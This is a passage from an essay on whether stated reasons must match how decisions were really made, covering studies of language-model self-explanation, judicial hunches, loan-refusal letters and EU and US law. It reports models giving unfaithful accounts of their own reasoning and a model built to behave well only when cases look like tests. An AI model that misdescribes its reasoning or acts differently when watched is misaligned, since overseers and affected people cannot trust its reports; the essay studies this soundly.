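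Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for choices where nobody had instilled weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These results approach the 0.80 found for people in one of the home studies, although the people had received no such training.

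This is good evidence that a model's report can match a complicated set of preferences. Plunkett and colleagues avoid calling it introspection, because learning to make Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe his tastes. Like the human study, theirs doesn't show what determined any one choice.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared how well a model explains itself with how well another model explains it. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict what the original would answer without the hint. The copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. The copy was also better at predicting what would happen when researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations, scoring 64.0% against Llama's 54.1%.

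The reason for the copy's advantage is less clear. The copy may be answering the question again without the hint, and its answer will usually match the original's because both have the same knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier experiments in which models predicted their own outputs. A person could predict her own answer to a sum by doing the sum, without learning why she gets it right. This explanation works less well for the replaced activations, where rereading the question isn't enough.

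In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represented. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, especially on complete activations. These results suggest that having similar internal workings to the model being described matters more than being that model, so another model may have most of the supposed privileged access if it is similar enough.

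Results from more varied behaviour are less favourable. For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model about the range.

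The researchers used thousands of such findings to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Predictions improved, including on kinds of prompt that hadn't appeared in training. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did, and they found no evidence of privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were also no better at predicting their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their wording is, than at predicting other models'.

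The positive and negative results may both be right. Li and colleagues asked about the effects of one planted hint or one replaced activation, where a copy of the model has an obvious advantage. Karvonen and colleagues asked about many kinds of behaviour in long replies, which a copy can't easily reproduce internally before answering yes or no. If so, a model's advantage is weakest for the behaviour people most often want it to explain.

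Most people who ask a model to explain itself are using one without this special training. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, though Li and colleagues had chosen questions where it changed about half the time. Training on full written explanations has had mixed results so far. When Karvonen and colleagues tried it, the explanations helped weak models predict the trained model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific changes that would supposedly alter that behaviour and were often wrong.

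## Whether a reason must describe the cause at all

When Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it misdescribed its own method but correctly showed why the answer is 95. On one view, this error is unimportant, because a stated reason should show that a decision is right and should not be judged by its faithfulness to how the decision was reached, which is a question for psychologists or engineers.

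### The judge who waited for a hunch

Some judges admit that they decide first and find their reasons later. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) described doing this as a federal trial judge in Texas. In a hard case he studied all the evidence and arguments, brooded over them, and waited for a "hunch". He looked for legal categories to support the hunch only after it came. In one patent case, the lawyers disagreed about whether a device was a real invention or just a mechanical improvement. Hutcheson announced that he would wait for a hunch. When it came, he ruled that the device was an invention and wrote an opinion so full of legal argument that both sides accepted the result.

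Hutcheson called a judge's published reasons the "apologia" for the decision. Historians usually count him among the Legal Realists, American lawyers who argued that judges often decide a case on other grounds and then find law to fit the result.

The standard reply uses a distinction from the philosophy of science. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the *context of discovery*, which is how a scientist comes to think of a theory, from the *context of justification*, which is how she shows others that it is well supported. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it fitted their experiments, and the daydream was not evidence for or against it.

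In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction between discovery and justification to courts. A hunch is part of how a judge reaches a decision, so it can't show that the decision is unjustified. Wasserstrom proposed a two-level test. A legal rule must support the decision, and considerations of justice bear on whether the rule is good. A reader can apply this test to an opinion without knowing anything about the judge.

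The case against requiring faithful reasons then runs as follows:

1. A decision is acceptable if sound reasons support it.
2. Anyone can check whether reasons are sound without knowing how the decider reached the decision.
3. So nobody needs to know how she reached it in order to judge whether it is acceptable.

If this is right, a lender should be free to give an applicant the best available reason for refusing her, even if that reason played no part in the refusal.

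### Proofs and loans

The argument works for mathematical proofs. If every step follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, whoever wrote the proof and whatever gave them the idea. The proof contains everything a trained reader needs to check it, and no equally good proof of the opposite conclusion exists. Few official decisions come with reasons that a reader can check this fully and that rule out the opposite decision.

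Suppose a lender has enough money for one more loan, and two applicants qualify. One has a higher income and the other has lived longer at her address, so there is a sound reason for choosing either. The loan officer chooses the applicant with the higher income because they share a religion, but tells the other in a letter only that the successful applicant had a higher income. The letter is true, but if the other applicant had been the one who shared the officer's religion, the officer would have chosen her and truthfully cited her longer time at her address. Participants who evaluated applicants for police chief did something similar when they gave education more weight if a male applicant had it.

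A sound reason may show that a choice was permitted without showing why the decider preferred it to another permitted choice. The decider can still give an honest reason when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Sarid and Ben-Zvi note in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that an agency facing real uncertainty may be able to meet its duty to give reasons by explaining, for example, that it had to decide quickly. Likewise, if the lender chose between two qualified applicants by drawing lots, it could say so.

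The argument's first premise also fails wherever the law forbids a motive. Refusing someone a loan because of her religion is wrong even if her income would have been a lawful ground. The lender might reply that it would have refused her anyway, and American courts sometimes accept this kind of defence. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a school board that had declined to rehire a teacher partly because of his protected speech could escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. That defence is a claim about how the board made its decisions, so showing that there were good grounds for not rehiring him would not be enough.

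The second premise fails when the audience can't check the reasons. An applicant who is told that her income is too low for the loan doesn't know how often people with that income default. She trusts the stated reason partly because she assumes that the lender relied on it and would lose money if it were a bad one. If the reason played no part in the decision, she no longer has that basis for trusting it.

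How someone reached a decision can therefore be evidence of whether it is a good one. Hutcheson's article keeps returning to Rabelais's Judge Bridlegoose, who reads all the papers in a case and then throws dice. A skilled writer could produce a respectable opinion for many of the dice's results. If only the opinion mattered, we would have no reason to prefer Hutcheson's hunches to the dice in those cases, but he plainly thought his hunches led to more just results. His modern defenders also rely on where hunches come from. *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch* (Berger, 2013) draws on research that treats intuition as recognizing a pattern stored in memory, which can mislead a judge but can also help her solve a problem. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats good intuition as a skill.

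The legitimacy of a legal decision also depends on how it was made and by what authority. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper about software that retrieves legal texts, argues that a legal outcome is legitimate only if people can reconstruct the reasoning and authority that produced it. It says such software should identify which official act gave a rule its force, and when. In the case of the humanities grants, even an excellent argument for ending a grant could not have given DOGE the power to end it.

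"How the decision came about" therefore covers several things. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, argues that the division between discovery and justification is too coarse, and proposes six categories that identify the reasons, acts and processes in each. These finer categories help because discovery includes both a judge's reasons for favouring one side and her mood that morning, and in most cases we can ignore her mood but still want to know her reasons.

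### Should judges be candid?

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether judges should say in their opinions what actually led them to the result. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer (2009) thinks many opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid, because they offer legal support for decisions that judges reached partly for reasons of fairness, good policy or even pity. The conventional wisdom, he says, is that opinions make a judge's choice look as if earlier cases had compelled it. As long as this is so, he concludes, people greatly exaggerate the importance of candour.

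Judicial candour can be important even if most opinions misdescribe how judges decide. Its importance depends on what readers lose without it. David Shapiro, who defended judicial candour in 1987, thought they lose a great deal, because legal limits on judges mean little if a judge can believe one thing about the law and write another.

Other scholars have asked judges for less than full candour. Scott Altman (1990) distinguished candour from introspection. A judge who sincerely believes that the law compelled her decision is candid when she says so, even if she is wrong about herself. Altman thought it might be better not to encourage her to examine her motives much further, since judges who believe that the law binds them may follow it more closely. Micah Schwartzman (2008) defended a duty of sincerity, under which judges should give reasons that they believe justify the result. Hutcheson's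 patent opinion could meet that standard if he believed his own arguments. A duty of sincerity rules out pretext but allows confabulation and rationalization.

Reasons that come after an initial hunch can still affect the outcome. Schauer mentions that judges talk about judgments that "will not write". A judge has a strong feeling about who should win, tries to write the opinion, finds no respectable argument, and changes her mind. If she does find respectable arguments, they are part of why her decision stood, even though they didn't cause her original hunch, and the opinion is faithful to that extent.

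But having to write an opinion prevents only decisions that the judge can't defend. It would not have stopped the loan officer who chose by religion, because either of her letters was easy to write. It also prevents fewer decisions when the writer is very good at finding arguments, as lawyers and language models are.

### A reason as a promise

Schauer gives another account of what reasons do, first developed in "Giving Reasons" (1995). A reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he carries one whenever rain is forecast. When the US Supreme Court said in *Brown v. Board of Education* that separate schools are "inherently unequal", it condemned every racially segregated public school, not just the ones in Topeka.

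Someone who gives a reason is committed to deciding similar cases in the same way, unless she can point to a relevant difference. Schauer compares this to making a promise, because other people reasonably rely on the reason. Stronger considerations can override the commitment. Courts sometimes prefer to give narrow reasons or none because a broad reason limits what they can do in cases they can't yet foresee.

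On this account, we should test a reason by what the speaker does next. Suppose the loan officer who refused a man because of the old lawsuit tells him in a letter that his income was too low, and from then on refuses everyone with that income. Her letter is still false about why she refused him, but it becomes a reliable guide for later applicants. However, to keep her word she has to refuse people she would otherwise have approved, and the first man still doesn't know why he was refused.

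A broken commitment can also be evidence about the original decision. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not enforce agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. Its reason was that private discrimination becomes the state's action when the state's courts enforce it. That reason would also have covered racial conditions in wills and the use of trespass law to keep people out because of their race, but the Court was unwilling to go that far. Schauer thinks a court's refusal to follow its own reason suggests that it never took the reason very seriously. That suspicion is fair, but the judges may have acted on the reason sincerely and realized only later how much it covered.

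A court that writes its own opinion can keep the commitment because it also decides the later cases, but a separate reason-giver often can't. The invented lender's letter program gives low income as the reason for refusing a woman in income band 3 with four years at her address. The next applicant has the same income and the same time at his address but lives in an unflagged district, so he scores 10 and gets a loan. The program has no control over the formula, so it can't ensure that later decisions follow the reason it gave. The tax office letter in *Pintarich* had a similar defect, since it announced a decision that the court held nobody had made.

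The lender itself could accept responsibility for what its letters imply. It would then have to keep its formula and letters consistent. Changing the formula to match whatever the program wrote would be absurd, so the lender would need to make the letters describe how the formula works. For a lender like this one, then, the commitment account still requires the stated reasons to be faithful to how the decision was made.

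The same problem arises when a language model explains itself. GPT-5.2 justified its answer to a driving dilemma by citing a principle of not taking active measures. When researchers swapped the men and women in the dilemma, its next answer did not follow that principle.

Committing the decider in later cases can't be the only purpose of a reason. Busy American appeal courts often write short opinions for the parties alone, and specify that these don't bind later cases. Such opinions would be pointless if a reason were only a promise about later cases. Schauer defends the practice as a way to tell the parties why the court decided as it did without committing it for the future.

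### Useful inventions

Cushman has a different defence of invented reasons. Habits, instincts and social norms hold useful information, but not in a form that people can reason with. A person can extract some of it, and use it elsewhere, by asking what beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible. Cushman describes this rationalization as rational action in reverse, and calls the result a useful fiction.

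An experienced loan officer might feel uneasy about an application, refuse it, and then tell herself that she did so because the applicant's employer had recently changed its name. If her unease came from years of seeing frauds, she may have found a real warning sign. She can look for it in other files and teach it to a trainee, even if she didn't notice the employer's name until after she refused.

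In a commentary published with Cushman's paper, the philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel objected that he had described only one kind of rationalization and understated its costs. People also look for arguments for conclusions they already want to accept, which can protect those conclusions from scrutiny. In another commentary, Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka argued that rationalization sometimes helps people by making their beliefs *less* accurate. They suggested that its main benefit is to make people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners in cooperation. This is close to Schauer's idea of commitment.

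The benefit Cushman describes depends on the original action being sensible. If the officer with the grudge persuades herself that men with the applicant's income are bad risks, she turns her grudge into a lending rule. The person who acted must also learn of the reason. If the officer's assistant invents a reason and files it without telling her, she learns nothing from it.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber go further and argue that reasoning evolved mainly for use with other people. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they say that people give reasons to justify themselves and to persuade, and evaluate other people's reasons to decide whom and what to believe. On this view, people produce reasons that are one-sided and not very carefully thought out because they can leave their listeners to find the faults.

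Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two of the researchers behind the swapped photographs tested this in 2016. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among participants who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

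These results support one part of the case against faithfulness, since they suggest that a critical audience can catch bad arguments whatever their origin. But the participants could see the whole problem, while a rejected applicant has only the letter. And even a very good critic cannot tell, by looking for faults in a sound argument, that it had nothing to do with the decision.

### Holding machines to the human standard

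Automated decisions have given this dispute practical importance. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, argues that public bodies should hold automated systems to the human standard of reason-giving, "no more, no less". The law requires a caseworker to give the legal basis for her decision, so that the person affected can challenge it, but not to explain how her brain produced the decision.

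Slosser proposes a procedure modelled on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can think. A caseworker and an automated system each draft a decision for the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, completes and signs the more convincing one. Her final version then goes into the system's training data. Slosser would use this procedure only for written decisions with many similar precedents, such as some benefit claims. He also admits that it could entrench the vague explanations agencies already give.

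The procedure rewards plausible drafts and trains the system to write more like them. Neither draft has to state what led its author to the outcome. This may not matter if the senior official considers the case herself and adopts the reasons as her own. But if both drafts recommend refusal, she may sign the better-written one without considering the case herself.

The legal standard for people is also higher than Slosser suggests. The law sometimes requires them to give the real reason for a decision, though it doesn't require a caseworker to explain what their neurons did. The Secretary of Commerce lost the census case because his stated reason was not why he had acted, and US lenders must name the factors they actually considered or scored. Holding machines to all the legal requirements that apply to people would in many cases mean requiring the stated reasons to be the real ones.

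Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply similarly to the argument that human minds are black boxes too. They say that administrative law requires motivating reasons, the ones an official acted on. Facts about brain chemistry can't count for or against adding a question to the census, so the official's explanation doesn't need them. An official can normally say what she took into account, whereas some algorithms use correlations that no one can follow. They add that explaining how an algorithm was designed isn't enough, and compare it to an administrator who refuses someone's benefits and, when asked why, says only how she was appointed and how careful she is to avoid bias.

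Sarid and Ben-Zvi present motivating reasons as an alternative to causes, but on Davidson's view a motivating reason is itself a cause of the action, so asking for it is still asking what produced the decision. They also assume that people usually know what moves them. That was largely true of the people who chose between homes but not of the stocking shoppers, so a human official can also fail to give the reason that moved them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that occasional mistakes don't make people inscrutable. They accept that an algorithm's accuracy may often be worth the loss of an explanation, but want agencies to recognize it as a loss.

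### What the law wants reasons for

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that a machine could give reasons without fulfilling the purposes of reason-giving in law, which is a deeper problem for the human standard. The table lists the four purposes the paper identifies. The last column goes beyond the paper's analysis and covers whether an unfaithful reason could serve each purpose.

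| Purpose | How giving reasons serves it | Could an unfaithful reason serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | The decider takes more care because she will have to justify the result | Partly, if she must find a sound reason before she commits herself |
| Due process | The person affected can decide whether to appeal, and on what grounds | Rarely, because she may contest the wrong point |
| Respect for people | The decider treats the person affected as someone who can understand and criticize the decision | No, because she would be criticizing something else |
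| Authority | People accept the decision more readily | Yes, until they find out |

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that most of these purposes depend on a human decider. A person who has to give reasons slows down, worries about her reputation and wants to avoid being overruled, while a predictive model does none of this. *Lost in Translation*, a longer article by the same three authors (2023), concludes that explanations of AI systems do little for either the decider or the person affected, but could be very good at strengthening the authority of the system as a whole.

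They consider this dangerous. They cite research that found GPT-4 good at writing coherent explanations even for wrong or nonsensical answers, and a study in which people complied more readily with a computer's request if it came with an empty justification. An explanation could therefore increase people's trust in a system without making the system more trustworthy.

Their point about better decisions is the strongest, because clearer or more accurate explanations would not make the model's decisions more careful. Their doubts about due process are less lasting, because they rest largely on the explanation tools of 2023, which produced rough estimates and charts that most people could not read. Even then, a lender that used a simple formula could tell an applicant exactly which factors lowered her score.

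They also show little about the people who choose and build the model, except that giving reasons probably affects them less, though the effect could still be considerable. A lender that must name every principal factor has a good reason to use a formula it can read, and to drop a district flag it would be embarrassed to put in a letter. But this pressure exists only if the letters must be accurate. If any sound reason were acceptable, the lender could keep the flag and buy a program that writes better letters.

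## What a faithful reason requires and how to test it

A lender that has to write accurate letters needs to know what makes a letter accurate enough. Every account of a decision leaves something out, so telling the lender to describe what produced the decision doesn't settle much. Five conditions make the demand more specific:

1. *Difference*: the stated factor made a difference to the outcome.
2. *Completeness*: the account leaves out no decisive factor.
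3. *Prediction*: a reader can use the account to predict decisions in similar cases.
4. *Evidence*: the account rests on evidence from the decision process, and not on what sounds likely.
5. *Independence*: the account passes a check that nobody trained or paid its author to pass.

Difference and completeness concern whether the reason is true, and prediction concerns whether anyone can use it. A lucky guess could meet all three requirements, but the person who receives it would have no good grounds for believing it, so the list also includes evidence and independence.

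### Changing the factors

The invented lender's applicant is in income band 3, has four years at her address and lives in a flagged district. She scores 6 and needs 8. In band 4 she would score 8 and get the loan, so letter A, which gives her income as the reason, meets the difference condition. Letter B, which cites a late payment, fails it because the formula has no term for late payments.

The test needs a limit on the size of the change. Forty years at the same address would get almost anyone a loan from this lender, but that doesn't make a short stay the reason for every refusal. Testers should stick to changes that make the applicant resemble other real applicants.

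Changing one factor at a time also gives the wrong result when two factors are each enough for a refusal. The earlier applicant who scored 3 still fails if the lender removes only her flag or raises only her income to band 4, but passes if it does both.

So testers should also change factors in combination, and look for the smallest combination that reverses the decision. Removing the flag, raising her income and deleting a late payment would reverse it too, but the result is the same if the late payment stays on her record, so it isn't part of the reason. There are only seven combinations to try with three inputs, but more than a million with 20, though only 190 of those are pairs.

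Sun describes a similar gap in explanations that score each word of a text separately. In one fact-checking example, the same name appears in the claim and in the evidence, and this match supports the verdict. Separate scores can't show the role of the match, so some methods score pairs of words instead.

Changing factors together can also mislead. The officer who stopped reading at the flag acted on the flag alone, but this test would attribute her refusal to both factors. A reason therefore need not meet the difference condition when there is good evidence of how the decider went through the file, though no such evidence could make letter B faithful.

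### What a letter may leave out

The woman who scored 6 would have scored 10 without the flag. Letter A omits a factor that was enough to reverse the decision, so it fails on completeness.

But two more years at her address would also have got her the loan, and letter A doesn't mention that either. A letter that had to list everything that could have helped would often list nearly everything in the file, so the lender has to rank the factors. The official commentary on US lending rules suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

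Suppose people who only just passed averaged 6 points for income, 3 for time at their address and −1 for the flag. The refused woman got 6, 4 and −4. She matched them on income, did better on her address and did 3 points worse on the flag. By this method the flag is the only reason, and letter A names a factor that it shouldn't. As with Shapley values, the answer depends on the comparison group. If she were compared with all applicants instead, and they averaged 8, 4 and −1, her income would also be a reason, though second to the flag.

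So a lender can reasonably leave out her time at the address, but not a factor that mattered more than the one it names.

Giving a faithful reason is harder when the reason must be kept secret. The law may forbid a bank from telling a customer that it suspects her of money laundering. The bank might be able to say that it is withholding a reason, but if even that would alert her, it may have to say nothing. Giving "insufficient income" as the reason would be a pretext, even if the bank had a good motive.

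*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) looks for omissions in the explanations of eight AI models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers removed one object from each picture, such as a backpack, then measured how much the probabilities of the model's answers changed and checked whether its explanation mentioned the object. Some explanations left out objects whose removal changed the probabilities a lot, and mentioned others whose removal had little effect.

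One of the scores they used shows how a pass-or-fail test can flatter a model. It counts a failure only when removing the object changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object:

score = 1 − (failures / all pictures)

Suppose the answer changes for 4 pictures out of 100, and the model never mentions any of the objects. It scores 0.96 across all 100 pictures, but 0 on the four where the answer changed. A model that named everything in every picture would get a perfect score on both measures. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation between how far the probabilities moved and whether the explanation mentioned the object, which a model can't raise just by mentioning everything.

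### Predicting the next case

Suppose the applicant takes letter A to mean that this lender refuses everyone below income band 4. The table gives the scores for people who, like her, have lived at their address for four years.

| Income band | Unflagged district | Flagged district |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, refused | 2, refused |
| 2 | 8, approved | 4, refused |
| 3 | 10, approved | 6, refused |
| 4 | 12, approved | 8, approved |

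She would predict six of the eight results correctly. One of her two mistakes would be about someone exactly like her except for living in an unflagged district. She would expect a refusal, but the lender would approve the loan. She would be right about all four people in flagged districts, so letter A would look faultless if the lender tested its letters only on her neighbours. Test cases have to vary the things that the letter doesn't mention.

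A better letter would say that she scored 6 and needed 8, and that she lost 4 points for living in a flagged district. It would also say that she would have got the loan if she had lived outside that district, had an income in band 4, or been at her address for six years. She still couldn't predict every case in the table, but she would know what to dispute and what to wait for.

A reason can predict decisions well without being faithful. If most people in the flagged districts rent their homes, "we refuse tenants" might predict many of the refusals, even though the formula ignores whether people rent.

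Some decisions also don't allow much prediction. If a lender draws lots between two applicants, people can predict only that each has an even chance. A judge who weighed a dozen circumstances in sentencing someone can't state a rule that covers the next defendant, though she may be able to say which circumstances would have changed her mind. It is fair to relax the prediction condition so that it requires only that the account let people predict about as well as the decider's own method allows, and make clear where it stops applying.

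### Evidence from the decision

A letter program that only guesses will often name a factor that mattered. We can test whether it is guessing by changing how the lender decides while keeping the outcome the same.

Suppose the lender drops the district flag and raises the pass mark to 11. The woman now scores 10, and the lender refuses her again. Her district no longer affects the decision, so the new letter shouldn't mention it, even if the first one did. A program given only her file and the word "refused" will write the same letter as before. Its letters don't depend on the lender's reasons, which is a serious fault even when the letters happen to be right.

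Experimenters can sometimes do the same with people, by exposing similar groups to different influences and seeing whether their explanations differ. Nobody can rerun one official's decision, so in practice we need records she made at the time.

Suppose a loan officer has died and left no notes, and a colleague has to explain one of her refusals. He goes through her old files and finds that she refused nearly everyone from the applicant's district. This is weaker evidence than a note in her handwriting, but it tells him more about how she decided than asking what lenders usually care about would. His letter should say that the reason is an inference, and so should a letter based on a surrogate model's estimates. The kind of evidence can vary with the circumstances, but there must always be some evidence of how the decision was made.

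### A check that the author wasn't trained to pass

Suppose the lender trains its letter program to reduce complaints, and complaints fall. The letters may have become more accurate, or the program may have learned to cite applicants' income because people rarely dispute that reason. The lender can't tell which happened from the number of complaints, because it trained the program to lower that number.

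More careful tests can lose their value in the same way. If the lender always checks its letters against the eight cases in the table, a program trained on the results can learn to do well on those eight. Auditors should keep some cases secret and make them hard to recognize as tests. The biased model that Slack's team built behaved well whenever a case looked artificial. A human author's incentives matter just as much. An auditor whom the lender chooses, pays and can replace is a weak check on the lender's letters.

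The method used to check explanations must itself be checked. This is easy for a formula, since anyone can redo the arithmetic. In the study of pictures, another language model judged whether each explanation mentioned the missing object. The researchers checked 141 examples by hand and found that the model had judged 130 of them correctly. In 17 of the 141, the picture edit or its description was faulty, which would distort the results even if the explanations were faithful.

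Independence is the easiest condition to relax. A careful loan officer at a small lender may write faithful reasons that nobody else ever reads, and hiring an auditor for every refused overdraft would be unnecessary. For small decisions, occasional random checks may be enough, as long as the officer can't predict which files will be checked. They aren't enough when the author has a strong motive to mislead. In the humanities grants case, for example, the government's first 27 documents would have passed any review that the government ran itself.

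### A good credit score and a refusal

The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to several of these conditions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK pressed for an explanation, she learned her score and that Dun & Bradstreet had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her.

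The score showed that CK had very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false, since she had actually been assessed as unable to pay even €10 a month. The problem was noticeable without seeing the formula, because the operator had refused her even though the explanation pointed to approval.

There might be an innocent reason. For example, the company might have made one assessment for the operator and shown CK another. The Court of Justice didn't decide what had happened. It held that CK could ask for whatever profile the company had supplied to the operator, and that the company had to explain why the two results differed.

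More generally, it held that people in CK's position have a right under EU data protection law to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely makes the result sound sensible. The company must explain even a complex procedure, but it can't just send the customer a complicated formula or a description of every step, because she couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

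A lender could use that suggestion to hide the flag. If the invented lender wrote to its applicant, "you would have been approved in income band 4", she would learn how a change would have helped her, but not about the flag. But the Court referred to variation in the data "taken into account", which would include her address, so a lender that picked only the convenient variation would be taking a risk.

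The ruling also covers how an explanation can be checked. An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have tested whether the company used the method it described. But the list would contain other people's data, and the company said its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making such a claim must give the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. A judge who sees the formula can check the explanation even if the customer can't. The Court also held that Austria could not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

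### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

CK's right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the same court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. But the right may not apply when a loan officer reads a model's score, thinks about it and refuses the loan.

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is meant for cases like hers. It covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

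The wording is looser than the Court's. A statement such as "The system produced a score, which our officer considered" describes the system's role but explains almost nothing. A court could read "meaningful" to require more, using *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as a model.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not postpone Article 86 itself, but it included the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 depends on that classification, so its practical starting date is less clear than in the 2024 text.

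### American credit rules after the withdrawals

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. As letters A and B showed, the rules are fairly strict about accuracy and omissions. They are weaker on prediction, because a letter that listed "income" and "district" could comply without telling the applicant how much either mattered.

The CFPB explained how the rules apply to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders that use complex algorithms, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the reasons in the CFPB's sample forms when those weren't the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it was cutting back its enforcement to what statutes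 require.

Such guidance never bound lenders, and the regulation that does bind them remains in force. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organization, counted 67 withdrawn documents and advised lawyers on how to keep using the documents' interpretations in court. The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026. According to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), the main changes concern other subjects, but one matters here. The bureau now takes the view that the federal statute doesn't make lenders liable for a policy merely because it harms one group more than others. An applicant who suspects that a district flag is a way of avoiding one ethnic group would need evidence of the lender's motive, and a letter that hides the flag doesn't tell her what to investigate.

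The bureau may have changed its position since. Liput (2026), who runs a company that sells risk-management tools, reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 in May 2026, requiring lenders that use machine learning to give specific and accurate reasons. His description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so he may have confused the two. Lenders have the same duty under the regulation whether or not the bureau issued a new circular.

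A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). This would expose letter B, since the list would contain no late payment. The flag would presumably be listed too, but a list of data doesn't show which items affected the decision. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint by the campaign group Better Markets that a federal bank regulator's AI framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons.

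### Models that people can read

This testing would matter less if the same process produced both the decision and the reasons. The invented lender already has a formula simple enough for this, a *scorecard*, which is a list of points that anyone can add up. Its letters go wrong only because the program that writes them has no access to the formula. With access, the program could work out the reasons by arithmetic.

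In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions and stop building separate programs to explain unreadable ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an unreadable model in every respect would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or income.

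One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. Because the rules are visible, a reader can see that they treat young men more harshly than young women, and may well object.

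Rudin's argument is strong for loans but weaker for photographs or long documents, where a short list of rules seldom does well. A scorecard with 300 entries is also too long for a person to follow. Even a short scorecard explains only why the lender refused this woman, not why someone at the lender decided to flag her district, which may be what she most wants to know.

### Writing the reasons first

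People can't publish a formula for their judgment, but they can write down their reasons before they decide. A lender could go further and split the job between two officers. The first reads the application and records the relevant facts. The second never sees the name or the file, and decides from that record alone. Her grudges can't affect the result if she doesn't know whose application it is, and the record contains all the information she had when she decided.

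The first officer's grudges can still affect the decision. If he wants a refusal, he can write "has moved house recently" about someone who has lived at the same address for four years. The second officer's reasons will faithfully describe what she relied on, even though the decision was really his.

Researchers have built AI systems in the same way. In a design that Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola published in 2016, one component selects a few phrases from a text, such as a beer review, and another predicts the reviewer's rating from those phrases. The phrases are the explanation, and they must have influenced the prediction because they are the second component's only input.

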